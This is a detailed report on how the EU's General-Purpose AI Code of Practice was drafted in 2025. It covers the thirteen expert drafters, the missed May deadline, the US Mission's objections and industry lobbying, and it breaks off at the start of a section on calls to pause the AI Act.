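# Pressure on the independent drafters of the EU's general-purpose AI code in 2025

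## Who wrote the code and why they could be pressed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary text that companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed thirteen independent experts, most of them academics, who drafted the code over about ten months. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025. That year, the drafters missed a legal deadline, the US government objected to their text, European companies campaigned to suspend the underlying rules, and Meta refused to sign the code. What the drafters gave up and how they defended the rest depended partly on how much freedom they had to begin with, and the AI Act set much of that.

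### The duties behind the code

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The definition that accompanies its *Article 55* covers AI models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fit into many different downstream products. It excludes models still in research or prototyping. The definition has no numerical threshold, so the Commission added a rule of thumb in July 2025. The Stack reported that, as a guide, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps used to measure computation). The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models of that size.

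Heavier duties apply to a much smaller set of models, those with systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the code, the law presumes that a model is this capable once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the lower figure. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a provider (the company or other body that places a model on the EU market) can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can amend the criteria as the technology develops.

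The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for every provider:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including how the provider trained and tested it, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rightsholders who have reserved their works;
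- publish a summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that organised the drafting and supervises general-purpose models. It wrote the template, so the drafters had no say over the fourth duty. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

Article 55 also requires providers in the top tier to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

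Neither article specifies how much testing is enough or what a copyright policy has to contain. EU product law usually leaves such detail to harmonised standards, which are drawn up by European standardisation bodies. A company that follows them gets a legal presumption of conformity. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, explained why lawmakers chose a code as a stopgap instead: AI safety was a young field with few settled practices, and the rules were to apply within twelve months, far too soon for the standards process. The code has a weaker legal effect than a standard, since following it helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not prove it conclusively.

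Article 56 of the EU AI Act sets out the procedure. The AI Office "shall encourage and facilitate" codes of practice and may invite providers to help draw them up. Civil society, academics and independent experts "may support the process". Codes had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no code was final by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could set common rules itself. The article does not provide for a panel of outside experts to write the text.

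### The thirteen drafters

According to Caroli, the AI Office first leaned towards a closed process, then opened it up in response to public and political criticism and went as far as appointing the panel of outside experts to lead the work. It announced their names on 30 September 2024.

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency | Nuria Oliver | Rishi Bommasani |
| 1. Copyright | Alexander Peukert | Céline Castets-Renard |
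| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake | Markus Anderljung, Anka Reuel |

The four working groups had five chairs because Working Group 1 covered two subjects and so had two chairs. Its members wrote the parts of the code that apply to all providers. The other three groups dealt only with models that carry systemic risk, and they wrote sixteen of the eighteen commitments in the third draft.

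Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, was the best known of the thirteen. Oliver directed a research foundation in Alicante, Samwald taught at the Medical University of Vienna, and Peukert was a copyright scholar in Frankfurt. Schaake had served in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 and was by then a fellow at Stanford. Seven of the thirteen were at universities in the United States, Canada or Britain, according to the biographies that IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted from the Commission's announcement. The AI Office, which did not pay them, chose them for expertise and independence, also considered geography and gender balance, and required that they have no financial interests in the matter.

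### How a drafting round worked

The AI Office planned three rounds with roughly the same steps. The dates below are for the round that began with the second draft and come from the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

1. On 19 December 2024 the AI Office published the draft and opened an online survey for written comments.
2. In the week of 13 January 2025 the four working groups met online, with the chairs and vice-chairs leading the discussion.
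3. In the following week the drafters held workshops for providers alone, and the chairs met a subgroup of the AI Board, the body in which the member states sit.
4. On 27 January a plenary of all participants heard a summary.
5. The drafters then revised the text and presented the third draft on 11 March.

In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the drafters report 427 written submissions to the consultation before the first draft, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, a total of 1,117. The Commission later reported more than 1,600 for the whole process, along with 40 workshops, so close to 500 more must have arrived after the third draft or through other channels.

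The schedule was hard on both participants and drafters. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, from 14 to 28 November 2024, according to the European Commission's announcement. The thirteen drafters, who were unpaid and had other jobs, then had three weeks to work through several hundred submissions and produce a second draft. Organisations with a standing legal team in Brussels could presumably keep up more easily than a small charity or a single academic, although the submission counts do not show whose comments were taken into account.

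Nearly 1,000 people attended the kick-off meeting. According to Caroli, more than two-thirds were individual experts and academics, 21 percent came from industry, and 4 percent were providers. Providers were heavily outnumbered, but participants did not vote. Providers also had a separate series of workshops with the drafters, on the ground that the code was addressed chiefly to them. The AI Office promised to share minutes with all participants. Caroli, writing as an outsider in late 2024 after one draft, nevertheless predicted that the frank exchanges would happen in those workshops and that the drafters would take provider feedback very seriously, because providers would have to carry out the measures. By March 2025 the chairs were planning extra workshops for civil society and downstream companies, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice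 published* (2025).

At the kick-off, the AI Office expected to present a final text in April 2025. By the end of March, its public timeline gave the date only as "From May 2025".

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 September 2024 | The opening consultation closes |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary; the AI Office names the drafters |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for providers |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
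| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, the last before the final text |
| 30 March 2025 | Written comments on the third draft close |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline passes without a code |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final text in three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission issues guidelines on which models and providers the rules cover; Meta refuses to sign |
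| 1 August 2025 | The AI Office and the AI Board publish their assessment that the code is adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |

### Wording, approval and signatures

The drafters controlled the wording and, unlike a standards committee, did not need consensus. In principle, they could adopt a measure that most participants disliked. But the AI Office ran the drafting process and gave them legal advice throughout.

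The experts who drafted the code did not have the power to approve it. On 10 July 2025 the Commission announced that it had "received" the code from them. Companies could rely on it only once the member states and the Commission had endorsed it, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Under the version of Article 56 then in force, the AI Office and the AI Board had to assess whether the code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could also give the code "general validity" throughout the EU by an implementing act, which a committee of member-state experts could block. Lawmakers abolished this power in July 2026. The amending law (Council of the EU, 2026) also made the Commission the sole assessor, though it must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

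The code could fail the adequacy test if it left out one of the legal duties. The Commission's position is that the code creates no obligations beyond the Act, so even a sensible measure was vulnerable if it had no basis in Article 53 or 55. Within these two limits, the main constraint on the drafters was what companies would agree to sign.

A code of this kind binds only the companies that sign it. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet every duty in the Act, but it has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the AI Office must judge case by case. If most large providers had refused to sign, the approved code would have had little practical use. The drafters wrote the third draft on the assumption that only a few providers would have models with systemic risk, and each refusal in such a small group would be conspicuous. In *The European Union's AI code of practice*,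 a briefing for members of the European Parliament, Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) described the signatures of all major providers as an important step in putting the Act into practice.

Companies could therefore bargain with their signatures, and the drafters had little to offer in return. They were unelected, and Article 56 gave experts only a supporting role. They could not fine a company that walked away or promise lenient treatment to one that stayed. The Commission held those powers, and its priorities had shifted since the Act became law. Marcelin and Apraxine point to its AI continent action plan of April 2025, in which it promised to cut red tape, and they describe a tension between turning legal rules into technical detail and simplifying them at the same time. A drafter who wanted to keep a measure that companies opposed could not be sure that the Commission, which had appointed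 the panel, would want to keep it too.

Companies' leverage had limits, though. A provider that refuses to sign faces the same law with less certainty about how to satisfy it, and the Commission expects non-signatories to report how they intend to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For the first year, the AI Office would treat a signatory that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the code had collapsed, the Commission could have written common rules with less input from industry. It therefore made sense for most providers to stay in the process and push for a text they could accept.

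### What counts as a concession

A change between drafts counts here as a concession if it weakens or narrows a duty as a critic had asked, whether or not the critic caused the change. Judging the cause takes more evidence, beginning with who made the request and whether anyone else made it too. Providers, a foreign government and the Commission's own lawyers may all have wanted the same sentence removed for different reasons.

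Dates can rule out some explanations for a change, but they are much weaker evidence for any particular one. A change already in the 11 March draft cannot be a response to a complaint first raised in April. A change that first appears in July came after nearly every form of pressure had begun, so its timing fits all of them about equally well.

The last check is whether the change would have made sense without any pressure. The drafters had to cut whatever went beyond the Act, so a change may have been legally necessary. They named simplification as an aim of the third draft, and the code plainly needed it after several rounds of comments from hundreds of organisations. But simplification was also the Commission's political programme and a standing demand of industry, so a cut made for simplicity may still have been partly a response to pressure.

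The removal of the key performance indicators (KPIs), which were meant for checking whether a company had met a commitment, illustrates how the test works. The second draft contained KPIs, but the third did not, and the drafters told participants not to expect them back. Article 56 mentions such indicators only "as appropriate", so the law allowed either choice. The drafters said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, so it is uncertain how much lighter the overall burden became. They credited stakeholder feedback for the third draft's changes in general but did not link this one to any particular group. Because the third draft is dated 11 March, demands first made after that day cannot have caused the removal. On this evidence, the drafters gave up a tool for measuring compliance, but the case for naming a particular party as the cause is weak.

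The drafters are unlikely to settle such cases soon, because they signed a confidentiality declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 unless the AI Office agrees in writing.

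## The missed deadline of 2 May 2025

The AI Act required the code to be ready by 2 May 2025, a date lawmakers chose to give companies time to prepare, but set no penalty for missing it. The Commission could write common rules instead only if the code missed the second date, 2 August. The final text came out on 10 July, almost ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply.

### How the date slipped

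The schedule first slipped in October 2024, before the US presidential election, so the new administration cannot have caused that delay. *Draft EU code for AI model providers delayed to mid-November* (Bertuzzi, 2024), a report for the regulatory news service MLex, cited an email in which the Commission told participants that it needed more time to process the opening consultation and write a first draft.

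The second delay came in February. The AI Office had promised the third draft for the week of 17 February, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Agence Europe's *Publication of third version of European AI Code of Practice postponed* (2025) reported that the Commission announced on its website that Friday that the draft would be delayed until the end of the month or early March. Kroet (2025), in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, attributed the decision to the drafters, who wanted to reflect the feedback they had received. The date for the final text also moved, from April to May at the earliest.

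The third draft appeared on 11 March. In its opening statement, published by the European Commission, the drafters wrote that "additional time for consultation and deliberation" would be needed, both among themselves and with outsiders. They added that the text still lacked the clarity and coherence they expected of the final version, but they cited the legal date of 2 May and did not propose another. Also on 11 March, MLex's *AI model providers see almost-final draft of EU code of practice* (2025) described the remaining work as relatively minor tweaks.

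Even minor changes would have been hard to finish in time. Written comments closed on 30 March, 33 days before the deadline. In the previous round, the drafters had needed 55 days to produce a new draft after comments closed. At that pace, they would have finished the final text around 24 May. The AI Office had also compressed the round's meetings into the second half of March. According to the European Commission's timetable, the plenary that was to summarise the discussion took place on 28 March, two days before comments were due.

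On 2 May, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers get confirmation of delays to EU code of practice* (2025) that providers had confirmation of the delay and might wait a couple more months for the code. The AI Office told participants that it expected to publish the code "ahead of August 2025" but gave no exact date, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025).

| Announced | What moved | Who moved it | Reason given |
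|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | First draft, to mid-November | The Commission | Time to process the consultation |
| February 2025 | Third draft, by about three weeks; final text, from April to May at the earliest | The drafters | Time to reflect feedback |
| Early May 2025 | Final text, from 2 May to some time before August | The AI Office | Longer feedback cycles; consultation on guidelines |

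The drafters therefore asked for the February delay and gave notice in March that they needed more time. The AI Office announced the May delay, partly because of its own consultation. It is uncertain whether the drafters wanted a delay as long as ten weeks or merely accepted it.

### Four explanations for the delay

In its message to participants, the AI Office gave as its first reason "extended feedback cycles (as requested by all stakeholders)". An official there told Kroet much the same in *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*, saying that the Commission had received requests to keep the consultations open longer. Dissatisfaction with the code was widespread. In March a representative of News Media Europe, a press publishers' group, had asked whether no code would be better than this one. STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose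 AI*, written for an association of scholarly publishers, lists Spain among several governments that wanted a comprehensive revision. These governments were not necessarily asking for more time, though a rewrite usually requires it.

Later events weaken this account. The AI Office did not publish another draft for general comment, so even if all stakeholders had asked for longer feedback cycles, most of them got no new text to comment on. STM noted after the postponement that there were still no details of the next chance to comment formally.

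MLex gave two reasons of its own. The first was that the Commission was preparing guidelines on which models and companies the rules cover and wanted to align the code with them, which matches the other half of the AI Office's message. The drafters had written in March that this guidance would appear close to the final text, so the plan predated the US government's letter of late April. The guidelines mattered to the drafters because, if they had covered companies that merely modify other firms' models, duties written for a handful of large developers could have applied to many smaller ones. But the AI Office allowed four weeks for comments on the guidelines, which can explain only part of the ten-week delay. The Commission published the guidelines eight days after the code.

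MLex's second reason was that the Commission wanted to secure the support of major AI companies amid pressure from the US government. Bertuzzi later explained in an interview with Jahangir (2025), in *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, that the Commission was under pressure to show that the AI Act did not hold back innovation, and that AI companies' signatures were the best demonstration available. Officials spent the weeks after the deadline in private talks with leading companies, which supports this reading. The AI Office official told Kroet that US companies had not changed their attitude to the code since the change of administration. Even if that is right, it doesn't contradict MLex's point, which was about what the Commission wanted from the companies.

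Parliamentarians also cited US pressure. Michael McNamara, co-chair of the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act, wrote in The Irish Times article *US pressure has complicated efforts to regulate AI* that some people in Brussels privately acknowledged that it had complicated the work. He also named growing nervousness in some EU capitals as a complication. His evidence is second-hand and his informants are anonymous, though he was well placed to hear such things. The US letter may have prolonged the delay but cannot have started it, because it responded to the third draft, in which the drafters had already asked for more time. General American hostility is harder to rule out as a cause, because Vice-President JD Vance had attacked the AI Act in Paris in February.

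CCIA, a lobby group for large technology companies, blamed the delay on the content of the drafts. Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, told Haeck (2025), in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, that months had been spent on "debates that went beyond the AI Act's agreed scope", including a proposal that legislators had explicitly rejected. He probably meant mandatory risk assessment by outside parties. CCIA had criticised the external assessments in March, and another lobby group, DOT Europe, had objected that the Act does not require them. The dispute over scope did take up time, but providers took an active part in it. Dropping the contested proposals would have ended that dispute but intensified complaints from publishers and rights groups, who were already saying that the same drafts demanded too little.

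These explanations are largely compatible. Disagreement over a text's scope prompts requests for more consultation, and a Commission that wants signatures has good reason to grant them. They differ mostly over who was to blame. CCIA faulted the drafters for overreaching, while McNamara faulted outside pressure.

Bertuzzi told Jahangir that the Act's deadlines were unrealistic, a more mundane explanation that fits the early delays better than any of these. Members of the Parliament had pushed for a tight timetable, and the Commission was used to the slower pace of competition cases. It had also spent almost a year looking for a manager for its AI safety unit. Workload and short deadlines can account for a slip into late May. The search for signatures, and US pressure with it, most plausibly made a difference in the further weeks up to 10 July.

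### Ten weeks without a public text

Between 11 March and 10 July, the public had only the third draft, while work on the text continued in private. *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that by 10 June the Commission was holding bilateral talks with leading AI companies to win their support, but had not yet shown them the copyright parts. Two weeks later, *AI model providers see revised EU code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that providers had received a shorter, revised draft of the rules on systemic risk.

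Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, and Amin Oueslati of the think tank The Future Society objected to this arrangement in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). They wrote that a few leading US companies had exclusive access to the latest version. In their view, by treating signatures as the measure of success, officials had invited companies to dilute the text by threatening not to sign.

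Caroli and Uuk (2025) were milder about the process in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. Uuk worked for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that took part in the drafting. They wrote that the drafters and the AI Office had worked "relentlessly" for two months to accommodate industry's concerns, and they found the separate workshops for providers understandable. But they added that civil society did not get the same treatment. Even the extra workshops the chairs had planned for it would have been of limited use to people who hadn't seen the text under discussion.

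The European Commission (2025) told the French Senate in a letter that it had passed the Senate's opinion on the code to the drafters before they finished. It also said that all member states had been closely involved through the AI Board's working group on general-purpose models.

The closing plenary took place on 3 July. Nearly a thousand people attended, according to Szczepanski (2025), in *AI Act*, and many expected to receive the code and the guidelines. The AI Office presented both documents but did not publish them. Caroli and Uuk say participants saw an overview of the final text. Participants without private access could therefore learn the code's outline that day but could not check its wording or propose changes.

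After the code was published, a group of members of the European Parliament complained in a letter to the Commission, which Andrews quotes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They asked how the Commission had safeguarded due process when it had not consulted Parliament on significant late changes, while most providers had "reportedly received the full text of the final draft". MLex's reporting confirms that providers had the revised safety rules by 24 June, but the evidence that they also saw the full copyright chapter before publication is weaker. It rests on the letter's claim, which is qualified by "reportedly".

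### What the delay cost and what it bought

A recital of the AI Act, which Szczepanski quoted on the day of publication, gives the purpose of the May date as "enabling providers to demonstrate compliance on time". A code published on 2 May would have given companies 92 days before the duties applied, but they got 23. When the code came out, the guidelines and the adequacy assessment were still to come, and the template for summarising training data followed only on 24 July.

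The first-year leniency towards signatories reduced the practical effect of the missed deadline. Bertuzzi told Jahangir that officials had first proposed it in private meetings with providers and admitted it only after press reports. The Star's *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules* (2025) reports that in early July, before the text was published, the Commission also suggested the end of 2025 as a date for applying the code. Fines were also impossible in the first year, so a company that signed in good faith ran little risk from the short notice.

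The political damage was greater, because the missing code gave opponents of the rules an argument for postponing them. On 30 June, 33 European startup founders and investors wrote that "companies cannot comply with rules that don't yet exist in workable form". On the day the code was published, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) began its criticism with the "months of major delays and missed deadlines", and the group called for more time. Caroli and Uuk replied that the rules had been in the Act since mid-2024 and that the code only helped companies follow them. This is legally correct but understates the problem, because the Act leaves so much of the detail to the code.

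The argument did not succeed for general-purpose models, and the duties covering them began to apply on schedule. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on regulatory learning under the Act, records that lawmakers in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

The delay gave the drafters 102 days after written comments closed, instead of 33. They used the time to shorten the safety rules and test the wording on the companies that would have to sign. McNamara and his co-chair Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, called the result a "compromise that retains core protections" in a statement summarised in MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act's code of practice* (2025). Both had also joined the complaint about how the Commission handled the last changes.

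A longer negotiation could easily have drifted. Discussing proposals to pause other parts of the Act, Bertuzzi told Jahangir that parties need a deadline to reach agreement when commercial interests are so high. For the code, that deadline was 2 August. On 4 July a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause in the legal timetable, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Providers could then expect to face the duties within a month, with or without a code, so a finished text was more useful to them than further delay.

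## The US government's objections

US Vice-President JD Vance set out the Trump administration's view of European AI rules at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. He opened by saying he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* reports that he also said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The EU law he criticised by name in that account was the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, but McNamara, writing in The Irish Times, took the speech to be aimed at the AI Act. Neither account of the speech mentions the code.

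### The April letter

In April, the US Mission to the EU, Washington's diplomatic office in Brussels, sent the Commission and several European governments a letter about the third draft of the code. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025), in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models*, reported on 25 April that the Mission opposed adopting the code in its current form.

The letter was not public, so this description of its contents relies on press accounts. *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli) cites people familiar with the letter, who said the Mission called the code excessively burdensome, raised concerns about the AI Act as a whole, and offered to have its technology experts explain the objections to EU officials. In another version of the story, Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, one unnamed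 person added that the Mission wanted implementation of the entire Act paused unless the EU dealt with the American concerns.

The fullest summary comes from Bertuzzi (2025), in *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice*, who saw a detailed commentary setting out the objections. He described the approach as an official démarche, a formal diplomatic request. The US government asked the Commission to pause the Act's implementation or at least to repair the code, with five changes:

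- more flexibility for companies;
- less prescriptive measures;
- closer alignment with the AI Act;
- stronger protection of trade secrets;
- a clearer relationship with EU copyright law.

Haeck of Politico, which obtained the letter, quoted its main legal claim: "Several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act." He added that the Mission used the Commission's new emphasis on innovation to argue for changes.

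Accounts differ on how much Washington wanted. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Mission insisted that the code be withdrawn. In Bertuzzi's version, a revised code was an acceptable second best. His version is probably more reliable because he had seen the commentary. His five headings cover most of the third draft. The request about trade secrets presumably concerned the documentation companies would hand over, and the complaint about prescriptiveness best fits the long safety sections.

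### Testing the claim about the Act

The third draft's Model Documentation Form was a template in which a provider would record facts about its model for the authorities and for companies building on that model. The form bears directly on trade secrets, so it is a useful test of the Mission's legal claim.

The Act contains no such form, but Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation. An annex lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and number of parameters, the origin of its training data, and the computation and energy used to train it. A code of practice is meant to give providers ways to carry out duties already in the law, and a form for recording these facts is one way to do so. A company could fairly object to an entry that went beyond the annex, but the objection would apply only to that entry.

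In their introduction to the draft's transparency section, published by the European Commission, Oliver and Bommasani wrote that Article 78 of the Act obliges recipients to protect trade secrets and keep the information secure against cyberattack. Heiber, in an undated paper for the US Chamber of Commerce, complained that the draft lacked robust security for the sensitive data that the AI Office would store. The worry was reasonable, because a legal duty of confidentiality does not guarantee good security. But it concerned how officials would handle the documents, and it does not show that the drafters had invented the duty to produce them.

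The Chamber had a stronger case when it objected to "extensive publication mandates". The only thing Articles 53 and 55 require providers to publish is the summary of training content, so any further duty to publish needed a separate justification. The Mission's statement was therefore literally true, at least of the form, but a measure that does not appear in the Act's text can still have a sound basis in it.

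### How far the letter repeated industry's complaints

Haeck noticed that the letter echoed what US technology companies and their lobby groups had been saying for months. The table compares Bertuzzi's list with some of the industry's complaints. One comes from *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper on the second draft filed in the German parliament's lobby register.

| American request | Similar complaint from industry |
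|---|---|
| More flexibility, less prescription | *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*: the code risks "overly prescriptive" rules |
| Closer alignment with the Act | Heiber: publication duties and testing by third parties go beyond the Act |
| Stronger protection of trade secrets | Heiber: companies might have to reveal secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones |
| Clearer relationship with copyright law | An Alphabet executive in February 2025, cited by Volpicelli and colleagues: the copyright guidance goes too far |

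Companies had also announced they would take their complaints to Washington. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, told a Brussels event in February that the administration was prepared to defend US technology companies. "Obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience," he said, according to Volpicelli and colleagues. Companies' views therefore likely shaped the letter.

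The overlap does not prove that they drafted it. The Mission could have found most of these points in public statements, and officials who wanted to protect American firms would have looked for the same weaknesses. The two sets of demands also differed. Heiber objected to lighter duties for smaller firms, an objection that is not in Bertuzzi's list, and the request to suspend the Act went well beyond the complaints about the code in the table.

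The similarity makes it hard to isolate the letter's effect, because if the drafters later softened a measure in the way the Mission wanted, they were also doing what companies had asked of them directly. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) covered an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying. The groups counted 15 US companies in the workshops that the chairs held for providers, and said that other participants were mostly limited to upvoting questions with emoji. The Commission denied favouring anyone, but the companies could put their case to the drafters in person months before the Mission wrote its letter.

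### Through Brussels and the capitals

The Mission addressed the Commission and national governments, which would decide whether the finished code was adequate, but not the drafters. It wrote in April, after the survey on the third draft had closed. Ordinary participants who missed that deadline had no formal way to comment again, but the Mission could take the same kind of legal argument directly to the officials who would judge the code. If those officials took the objections seriously, the drafters would have to as well, because they needed the officials' approval. There is no public record of whether the AI Office passed any of the American requests on to the drafters.

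National governments also had to consider trade. EUISS (2025), the EU's own foreign policy institute, describes how President Trump used Europe's dependence on American technology in his wider trade war, including by threatening retaliatory tariffs. Neither Haeck nor Volpicelli and colleagues report a tariff threat in the letter, but governments could easily connect the letter to the trade war. In the week that the press revealed the letter, the EU fined Apple and Meta a combined €700 million under its competition rules, and a spokesman for the US National Security Council called the fines "economic extortion".

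McNamara's June article suggests that some member states did make the connection. He wrote that they feared more trade disputes when they could hardly withstand the existing ones, and he treated Poland's call to pause parts of the Act as an early warning. He did not say that the letter had prompted Poland's call, which European companies also supported.

Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that US companies were refusing to sign the code to show support for their government. Their example was Meta, which had announced its position in February, before the letter and the third draft. The AI Office official who told Kroet that US companies had not changed their attitude also called them "very proactive". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic later signed, which fits the official's account better, although an official hoping for signatures had reason to sound confident.

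### The replies

The Commission said little publicly about the letter beyond confirming receipt. Agence Europe reported that the Commission would not back down on the code, and the Commission kept to its plan to finish it before August. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told Haeck that signatories would benefit from more trust and a lighter administrative burden. In practice, the Commission refused the American request for a pause but left open the request for changes, since the drafters were still revising the text.

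Members of the European Parliament were already worried about American pressure before the letter. In March, Benifei and other lawmakers protested to the Commission that the third draft made assessing some risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary. Benifei, who also chaired the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, said there was pressure from Washington (Meyer, 2025, *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*). He thought it naive to expect concessions to satisfy the administration, "because it would never be enough". He offered no direct evidence that this pressure had shaped the third draft.

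Benifei kept up the counter-pressure after the draft, telling Haeck in May that the code should not be designed primarily to make providers happy. PYMNTS, citing MLex, reported that he and his colleagues were considering taking the Commission to court if the code contradicted the Act. That threat complicated the American demand for closer alignment with the law. Both sides wanted the code to match the Act, but the Mission took this to mean removing measures that the Act did not mention, while the lawmakers wanted to restore duties that they had negotiated and the drafters had made optional. The Commission could not satisfy both by appealing to the Act's text, because they disagreed about what it required.

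McNamara was more pessimistic. In June he called the negotiations a "slow-motion tug of war" and warned that the code could become a fragile compromise between Silicon Valley and rightsholders.

Bengio appears to be the only drafter who commented publicly on the letter. He said that the drafters should treat it as helpful suggestions and not as an attempt to find fault with the code, according to Hersey (2025), in *US critique of EU's AI code of practice is helpful*. He also called the drafting process "exemplary". His remarks, reported on 14 May, show that at least one chair knew of the American objections while the text was still open, but it is unclear from them whether he accepted any. His tone was sensible for someone who needed American companies to sign, and it put the US government on the same footing as the hundreds of others who had sent comments.

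Schaake, the drafter with the most political experience, had welcomed the lawmakers' suggestions in March and told Meyer that the drafters looked forward to engaging further with all stakeholders. She was replying to the Parliament's complaint and did not address American pressure. She has since discussed the Trump administration's backlash against EU digital law, including in *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (Radsch and Schaake, 2025), but that discussion concerned the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition among large platforms.

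### After the code was published

American criticism continued after the final text was published, though the argument changed. On 30 July 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, answered questions about the code at an event in Washington. He said the EU had American companies "over the barrel of a gun", because those that did not sign the code would face a stricter and poorly defined law, according to the transcript in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He called these tactics "very unfortunate", but did not criticise any particular measure in the final text or urge companies to refuse it.

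Kratsios had a point about the incentives, since the European market is too large for most providers to abandon and refusing to sign means more work. But providers that refuse have the same legal duties as those that sign. He was less accurate about the code's origin. He attributed it to the EU's inability to implement the Act, but Article 56 had provided for codes of practice from the beginning. *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that a former EU policymaker strongly disputed Kratsios's assessment.

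At the same event, Kratsios called it "critically important" for the US government to evaluate whether AI models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The code's safety chapter requires companies to assess the same danger. But he objected to letting such risks dominate AI policy, and he preferred regulators in each sector, such as medicine or transport, to a single law for all AI. On this danger at least, the dispute was mainly about who should regulate and how.

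Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, gave the European answer a month later in CSIS's *Inside Europe's AI Strategy with EU AI Office Director Lucilla Sioli* (2025). Asked about the American view that Europe overregulates, she replied that the Act left about 90 percent of the AI market unregulated, exempted research, and replaced what might have been 27 national laws. Most of this defends the Act's rules for particular uses of AI and does less to answer complaints about the code, because the duties for general-purpose models apply whatever customers use them for. She responded more directly to the charge of coercion, saying that companies that had not signed would simply get more questions and that there was nothing "particularly unfriendly" about it. She also said that European and American bodies were still testing models together.

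In April 2026 the administration was still attacking EU digital regulation, according to EPIC's *U.S. civil society groups call on the EU to protect digital regulations* (2026). The American groups that signed the appeal urged the EU to hold firm, arguing that its effort to simplify its digital laws had not appeased Washington and had given critics a new means of attack, much as Benifei had predicted a year earlier. The appeal concerned digital law in general, and it is unclear whether the administration's position on the code had changed since Kratsios spoke.

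## The campaign to stop the clock

In April 2025 the US Mission asked the Commission to pause the AI Act. By early July, European founders and chief executives were also asking for a pause, partly because the code was missing. They wanted a clock-stop, a law that suspends the dates on which parts of the Act begin to apply. The EU had passed one a few months earlier for companies' sustainability duties. A clock-stop leaves a law's requirements unchanged but gives lawmakers time to change them before anyone has to comply.

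### Support from governments

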